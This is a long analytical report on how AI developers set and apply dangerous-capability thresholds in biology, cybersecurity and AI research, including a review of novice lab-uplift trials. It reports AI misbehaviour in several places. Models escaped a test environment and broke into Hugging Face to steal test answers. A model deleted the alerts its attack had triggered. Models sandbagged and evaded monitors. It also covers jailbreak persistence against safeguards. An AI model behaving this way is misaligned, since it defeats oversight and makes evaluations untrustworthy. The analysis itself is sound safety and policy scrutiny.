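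A more basic weakness is that xAI did not specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. A low answer rate on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a user who can try again. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 would more likely than not get an answer. Real attempts are not independent, which can make things worse because a method that works once will often keep working. AI Lab Watch therefore wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards and to plan for noticing and fixing successful attacks, but xAI described neither.

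xAI also claimed that its security could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch found this implausible and noted that xAI had given no evidence for it. OpenAI had been vague about which thieves it could stop, so xAI's claim was in one respect more specific, but it was no easier to check.

By 2026 xAI had thresholds, and it placed its new model below them. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a score of 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the company concluded that the model offered limited practical help to someone already trained. That conclusion does not directly address novices. Outsiders also cannot check how close the model came to the thresholds, because the framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June gives no figure in its sections on biological risk and on when a risk is acceptable. If the threshold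 is a score on this virology test, it must be more than three times the expert average that xAI had cited a year earlier.

xAI had said in 2025 that its topical filters covered all its products, but the new card says they run on "some deployment surfaces". The company reported that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology request in an internal test. In outside tests by the company LatchBio, which disguised hazardous work as ordinary research, it refused 59.2 percent and completed 64.8 percent of the harmless tasks. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), no other model LatchBio tested exceeded 50 percent on both measures. xAI wrote in the same post that it considers refusing legitimate biology as serious a risk as helping an attacker.

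### Meta's threshold and its reversal in 2026

Meta had a published framework throughout 2025. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), published in February, named cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as Meta's two main concerns, and argued that America needed openly available models to stay ahead.

Meta's threshold was hard to reach because it required a model to "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attack scenarios Meta had defined. Read literally, this excludes a model that gives the same help as a competitor's product. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had avoided this problem through their choice of baselines. Under Meta's wording, each capable model a rival released made Meta's next one less likely to count as dangerous.

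Ho and Berg found that Llama 4's test results are also weak evidence. They mention that Meta had run an uplift trial on an older model, Llama 3, though the Future of Life Institute's July comparison lists no such trial for the company. The Llama 3 trial was a written exercise, like Anthropic's trial of Claude.

In 2026 Meta changed both its threshold and its conclusion. Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario, which more than one model can do. Meta still compares each model with similar ones from other companies, but a rival's product no longer, by definition, keeps a model below the threshold.

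Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, contains what amounts to a precautionary designation. Meta was "unable to rule out" that the model could materially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it treated Muse Spark as "high risk" before safeguards. It then added refusals and monitoring, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark ran inside Meta's own products, where these protections could work. Meta kept the high-risk finding for the next version in July, when it also opened the model to outside developers, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

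### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral

Much of the public evidence about DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in 2025 came from OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. In that study, DeepSeek R1 scored within a few points of a model that roughly matched o3. R1 was therefore not far behind o3, which OpenAI had described as on the cusp of High. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek had published no known biological test of it.

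METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December. The list includes Meta and xAI but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Those last three therefore entered 2026 without a published policy that METR counted, and without a public threshold against which anyone could judge their models. This does not mean that their models were equally dangerous or that they had no safeguards. Ho and Berg's finding concerned only what the companies had disclosed.

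### When a rival offers the same help

A developer's safeguards stop an attacker only if the attacker uses that developer's model. Suppose four models give equally useful help, three of them block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and the fourth blocks none. If all attackers know this and can use any model, the safeguards achieve almost nothing. If attackers pick a model at random, the safeguards still stop about 71 percent of requests. The benefit is usually somewhere between these extremes, depending on how well informed and persistent the attackers are.

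The advantage also fades with time, because a developer whose model is clearly the most capable can keep its extra help from attackers only until someone else catches up. In Meta's 2026 tests on the main obstacles to a biological attack, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and an open-weight model that Meta did not name scored 56.3. On that measure, people could already download a more capable model than the one Meta's safeguards protected. But Muse Spark scored higher on the matching chemical test, so its safeguards were not redundant.

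AI Lab Watch concluded that a hosted model only needs to avoid giving attackers more than they can get from open-weight, stolen or poorly protected models. This is a reasonable way to measure the harm from one release, but it also lets every company justify its own release by citing other companies' models.

OpenAI dealt with this problem in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions then apply:

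- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Strict protections might then burden legitimate scientists for little benefit. The company included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

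That condition is weaker than it sounds, because it compares OpenAI's safeguards only with those of the least careful company. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could satisfy it with safeguards that stopped 25 percent, even if its own had previously stopped 95. The limit on overall risk therefore matters most. In the example with four models, that limit would forbid the change if attackers chose a model at random, since many of them would now get help from OpenAI. It might allow the change if they had all moved to the unprotected model already. OpenAI would have to estimate which was closer to the truth, despite having a stake in the answer.

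The requirement to confirm a rival's capability gives more protection, at least in principle. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of High capability in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which it could test without refusals and at any length. It would be hard for OpenAI to claim firmer knowledge of a competitor's model. Grok 4 was an obvious candidate for such a confirmation in July 2025, yet OpenAI applied its new safeguards to ChatGPT Agent a week after Grok 4 launched, and to GPT-5 in August.

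Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on a High model are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgement, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a competitor without announcing any adjustment.

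### Whether the designations influenced rivals

There is little direct evidence that the designations led other companies to adopt safeguards. xAI had planned filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction in its February draft, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It had also promised an updated policy within three months, but took six to publish one. xAI introduced keyword filters in July and published a model card in August, both after public criticism. Marks had based his criticism on what other major developers did, so their example may have put pressure on xAI, although the company credited its work with outside experts when it explained its filters.

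Meta's case looks more like imitation. In 2026 it described a risk it could not rule out in almost the same words Anthropic had used, and like OpenAI, it rated its model, Muse Spark, first without safeguards and then with them. But Meta justified its decision with its own test results, and Muse Spark was a new model, so Meta might have reached the same conclusion independently.

Developers copy one another's procedures. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its capability and safeguards reports paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Both examples predate the first designation.

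There is clearer evidence of regulation's influence. xAI's 2026 framework cites the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act as the source of its main risk categories. METR's December 2025 comparison covers that code and California's Senate Bill 53 as well as the companies' voluntary promises.

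## The practice beyond biology: cybersecurity and AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set capability thresholds outside biology, including for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research. Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network or search real software for unknown flaws, but they cannot ask a novice to make a real pathogen. A developer that suspects its model has a dangerous cyber capability therefore has a better chance of finding out.

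### Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold below Google's cybersecurity CCL, which concerns help with high-impact attacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the CCL but put safeguards in place anyway. It reported no period of doubt like the one over Deep Think and CBRN weapons.

To set the threshold, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost, so that it could assess how far a model could lower those costs. Its main test had 12 hard challenges, each covering a single task, and a challenge counted as solved if one of at least ten attempts succeeded. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6, and Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, solved 11. Google then tried Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model completed none, and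 Google concluded that it was also below the CCL.

The second test is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a serious attack alone. But the results were preliminary, and the CCL concerns how much a model helps people. A skilled attacker could take over wherever the model gets stuck, so a model that never finishes an attack might still make one much less work.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High designation in cybersecurity

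In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It had given a similar warning about biology five months before releasing ChatGPT Agent.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. A model is High in this area if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough".

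OpenAI explained its reasoning more clearly for cybersecurity than it had for biology. It studied past incidents and found that severe harm always required three skills: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing threshold. Passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for High, so the tests can only rule High out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

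The card also reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Same level | Same level |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in real web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
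| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | Not given | None solved |

The improvement was mostly in attacks with many steps. In one Cyber Range scenario, the new model found an unintended flaw in the test environment and used it to delete the alerts its attack had set off. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would therefore pass more often than not, but on a real network its failures might alert the defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulated networks had no such defences.

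OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, on which the two models scored 3 percentage points apart. It ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. If this test decided the designations, that small difference separated a model OpenAI could rule out as High from one it could not.

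OpenAI and Google also responded differently to similar results. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both did well on narrower tasks but completed none of the most realistic scenarios they were given. Google took this as confirmation that its model was below the threshold, while OpenAI still treated its model as High. Both decisions may be right because the tests and thresholds differ, but OpenAI needed less evidence to act.

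The safeguards, including two automated monitors, resembled those for ChatGPT Agent. But many more people have good reasons to ask about hacking than about dangerous viruses, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI therefore gave logged-in users the advanced capabilities by default and asked those who often used the riskier ones to verify their identity. Testers found ways around one of the monitors before launch, but OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it expected to detect offenders and fix weaknesses.

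Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the designation less carefully. He called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported.

### The complaint under California law

Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without a safeguard its own framework required. The allegation mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

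The dispute concerned a model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research. OpenAI requires safeguards against this danger for large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The requirement has no further condition, but OpenAI describes the risk in terms of High capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

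OpenAI argued that the safeguards were needed only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated the second. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

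The critics' reading is more natural, because OpenAI stated the requirement without the condition. OpenAI's reading is possible, since the risk it described does depend on autonomy. OpenAI could also have made this argument in a formal safeguards report, because its framework accepted a model's inability to act autonomously as one type of evidence that the model is safe from misalignment. Instead, it wrote that its internal monitoring would not yet be adequate for such a report.

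OpenAI also applied opposite burdens of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on hard problems over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard here, it probably could not have ruled out autonomy either.

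### Whether a precautionary label carries the full duties

OpenAI's framework attaches duties to models that reach a threshold. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it has no rule for treating a model as though it had reached one, so a precautionary designation makes SB 53 harder to apply. A similar problem had arisen over what Anthropic promised to do by the time it "reached" ASL-3.

On one reading, a company has no duties until it confirms that its model has a high-risk capability, so its safeguards are voluntary and it can choose among them. A company could then avoid the law by never confirming anything. On the other reading, the company accepts all the duties when it adopts the label. This protects the public better but puts the cautious company at a disadvantage, because a competitor that cleared an equally capable model on weak evidence would have no duties unless someone successfully challenged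 that decision.

The second reading fits this case better, because OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and it would be odd if that phrase left out one of the safeguards on the list. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. OpenAI did not argue that a precautionary label carries lighter duties. It relied on the autonomy condition, so the dispute left that question open.

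There is no public ruling on the complaint. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Attorney General Rob Bonta was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Bonta was responding to later events.

OpenAI may also have changed which of its promises are legally binding. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's new complaint that OpenAI had not assigned its recent models the risk tiers it promised in that document. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

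Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. If courts look only at such documents, a precautionary designation under a voluntary framework may have little legal effect.

### Astra: from possible to confirmed

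A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Several experts thought these models had already reached Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that on a plain reading they had, but said it was unclear whether the flaws they had used were severe enough. He also noted that they had worked independently for days, which undermined OpenAI's February argument about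 autonomy for these newer models.

OpenAI did not say at the time whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It also said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

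OpenAI had announced its earlier High designations when it launched the models. It made this announcement during development because a Critical model needs extra safeguards even if the company never releases it. The framework also requires these safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the requirement applied here without a confirmed capability.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led sessions, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system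 and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI had lacked this kind of evidence when it made its precautionary designations. Astra could not have memorised a flaw that was still unknown, and the working attacks were examples of what the threshold describes.

OpenAI still had to use some judgement. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI also did not specify how much the experts guided the model. But the tests had shown that Astra had the capability, and the remaining doubt was mostly about how widely it applied.

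Some news coverage went beyond the evidence available at the time. On 25 August, Fortune (2026) described Astra as having reached the threshold, a week before OpenAI said it had.

OpenAI responded to this doubt after 7 August by pausing internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delaying parts of the model's development and its release. It had separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back some larger training runs for future versions longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

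OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some work on Astra, with smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It described many new safeguards meant to stop malicious users and to contain a model acting on its own. But it did not publish criteria for judging whether the safeguards met either aim, so outsiders cannot easily tell when the duty to halt ended.

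OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Within a month, OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out a capability to confirming it. The opposite happened with Deep Think, which Google cleared.

### AI research: a threshold that includes expectations

A model that speeds up AI research could leave developers less time to notice and control other dangers. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in this area if its effect, compared with 2024, is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of Google's two thresholds requires that use of the model has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects a large acceleration.

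In early 2026, OpenAI could still conclude that its models had not reached its High threshold for AI research. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on two tests, one on reproducing changes to OpenAI's own code and one on diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. In March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High. Google had earlier found Gemini 3 Pro well below its alert threshold on research tasks that take people several hours.

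Such results are reassuring only if the model did its best. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did badly on purpose on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Neither finding shows that a model hid its research ability, but both make a low score less convincing.

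Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing dated 10 November, it wrote that this determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

This differs from its decision on Claude Opus 4, where a better test could in principle have resolved the uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is a doubling of research speed, and that careful measurement shows the present model increases it by 30 percent. The developer can then rule out that the present model doubles research speed, but if it expects its next model to do so, it has still met a threshold that includes expected capabilities.

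Anthropic's policy lists an expected acceleration as one way to meet the threshold, so the company could say it had met the threshold without claiming to have seen the acceleration. Its statement is therefore not a precautionary designation in the usual sense. OpenAI's decision on GPT-5 was also partly about future models, but OpenAI's biological threshold concerns what a model can do now, so the company could only treat GPT-5 as High rather than declare that it had met the threshold.

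A forecast gives more warning than a test of a finished model, which is useful if progress may speed up quickly, but it is harder for outsiders to check. On 5 November, METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This supports Anthropic's forecast and suggests that some acceleration was already visible, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

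## Laboratory trials of whether models help novices

The biological designations of 2025 left open whether a person with little training can do more dangerous laboratory work with a model than with the internet alone. The largest experiment to test this in a laboratory ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

### Anthropic's pilot and its case for concern

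Anthropic ran a small wet-lab trial in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well. Because beginners succeeded even without Claude, it had little room to help, and the pilot was weak evidence for or against uplift. The results also suggested that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many people assume.

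In September 2025, Anthropic said it remained concerned because a capable model might guide a user through a failed experiment, which a website cannot do, and pass on practical knowledge that is hard to find on an internet full of contradictory information. It also said that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had made materials less of an obstacle. Anthropic described an attack as unlikely but potentially very severe, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

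Anthropic's main evidence was its written-plan trials, in which Opus 4 had raised participants' scores about 2.5-fold. The company noted that a similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model. It helped sponsor a much larger study to find out whether better plans led to better laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

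Panoplia Laboratories, a research non-profit now called Active Site, ran that study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Google considered the study's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The full results are in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The industry's Frontier Model Forum and two non-profits, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the laboratory samples did not know which group had produced them.

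The trial had 153 participants. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were therefore fairly similar to the people Anthropic's threshold describes.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with chatbots blocked. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

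The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocol and no instructions on which materials to use.

### What the participants achieved

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, and so did five of the 76 without. The table gives the share of each group that completed each task, and the rate with models divided by the rate without:

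| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

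Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The cell task came closest to significance. The group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent succeeded with models and 63 percent without, a significant difference. But the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance.

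The group with models also got further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's team, counts the steps differently and reports 16 out of 17. Both counts look more impressive than they are. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the fourth, so a few extra people who start a task and persist can put their group ahead at every step.

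Success was concentrated in a few people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have done both, but at least five did in the internet group and four in the other. Some novices are apparently much better at this work than others, with or without a model. Participants with higher scores on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at growing cells. This matters because a real attacker may not be an average novice.

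### What the null result can rule out

The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4 percent of the model group (about 31) would complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters expected fewer successes but still a large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them.

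Only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, so one or two people can reverse the result. The ratio of 0.79 suggests that models made success less likely, but if two more people in the model group had succeeded, it would have been 1.18.

The trial could detect only a large advantage. With the internet group's five successes unchanged, the researchers' test would have found a significant benefit only if at least 13 people in the model group had succeeded, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Twelve successes, more than double the internet group's rate, would still have counted as a null result.

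A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Hong and colleagues calculated this for two possible effects, starting from the internet group's success rate:

| If models really... | Success rate would rise from 6.6% to about | Chance that the trial detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled the odds of success | 12% | 36% |
| Tripled the odds of success | 17% | 73% |

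The trial would therefore have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times out of three. It is fairly good evidence against a tripling but weak evidence against a doubling. It would be an easy but serious mistake to read "no significant difference" here as "no difference", because many people would consider a doubling meaningful help.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure lay between 0.69 and 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the most likely result, but no benefit is still plausible.

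The upper ends of the ranges for the core tasks, 2.62 in the direct comparison and 2.35 in the combined one, are both below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times for acceptable uplift. This is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, though the trial covered separate laboratory tasks and Anthropic's limit applied to a whole project.

### Wrong advice and untrained users

A trial like this measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. Participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, and those in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But usage varied greatly, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to watch than to read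 about.

The trial gives little support for the idea that better users would have got much more out of the models. People who used the models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for such comparisons. However, heavy users may have been the ones who were struggling, so this does not rule out that skilful use helps.

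The models were part of the problem. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when helping participants choose the right DNA pieces and chemicals. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, looked more closely at this task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. This made it seem that nearly everyone knew what to do but most lacked the manual skill to do it.

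But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded at the bench, a rate of 41 percent instead of the 21 percent that the original count implied.

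If all 60 had started with the right approach and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have assembled the DNA correctly, compared with the 14 of 76 who did in the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have turned the model group's slight disadvantage on this task into a clear advantage.

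Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team had identified, and cope better with badly written prompts. They therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence comes from reading old conversations and testing newer models, so it can't show how many more novices would finish the physical work.

The trial also gives some evidence against treating inexperience as a reliable barrier. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although people traditionally learn this from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The low completion rates on the other tasks make this claim harder to accept for novices working alone to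 a deadline, but the notebooks show that some of those failures had nothing to do with manual skill.

### Harmless tasks and determined attackers

The researchers chose safe materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. These precautions were necessary, but they left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or connect the tasks into one project. According to Active Site, the virus they produced is generally easier to make than influenza. Someone who succeeded in this trial might therefore still fail at every real attempt.

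Other features of the trial made success harder than it would be for an attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home, and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker could work for a year, hire a tutor, repeat failed steps and practise using the models. Participants were also paid by the hour and had little to lose by leaving a task mostly unfinished.

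The deadline matters especially because models seemed to help people start sooner and get further. With a few more months, some of those who ran out of time might have finished, and the gap between the groups might have grown. It might also have closed if people without models eventually solved the same problems on their own. An eight-week trial is too short to show which would have happened.

These differences have a clearer effect on success rates than on uplift. If a real project is much harder than the trial, both groups will do worse, but the ratio between their success rates could rise or fall. A model might make a larger difference when there are more decisions to get right, or no difference if some obstacle stops everyone.

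### Larger effects on paper

Text-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices answered biology problems on a computer, with or without models, and did no physical laboratory work. According to Scale AI, the study used ten tasks from eight sets of tests, including virology troubleshooting and DNA design, and the longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

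The study's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. The average scores on three of the tests were:

| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
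| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design exercise | 16.7% | 77.8% |

The effect is large and statistically solid, but it was measured on the kind of question that models already answer well. A novice who copies a model's answer to a virology question gets the same mark as one who understands it. In a laboratory, that novice would still have to recognise any mistake in the answer and carry out the work.

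The DNA design exercise had the largest gap in the study, yet many participants in the Active Site trial went wrong on a related choice made on a computer. The two tasks differ, and the models may too, but the contrast also suggests that novices do better when someone has already defined the problem. In the laboratory trial, they first had to work out what to ask and which details to give the model.

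The UK AI Security Institute reported stronger results from laboratory work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recovering a virus, compared with using only the internet. It also found that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help.

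The first finding concerns protocols, so it is closer to a written-plan trial than to the Active Site result. The second shows that success is possible, but uplift depends on how many people would have succeeded without the model. A few people in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks with only the internet. Hong and colleagues place the institute's laboratory work among earlier studies that were short or had at most ten participants.

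*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, calls the laboratory evidence mixed. It suggests that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the Active Site trial, prior experience did not significantly change how much models helped with growing cells, but hardly any participants had much experience, so the idea remains largely untested.

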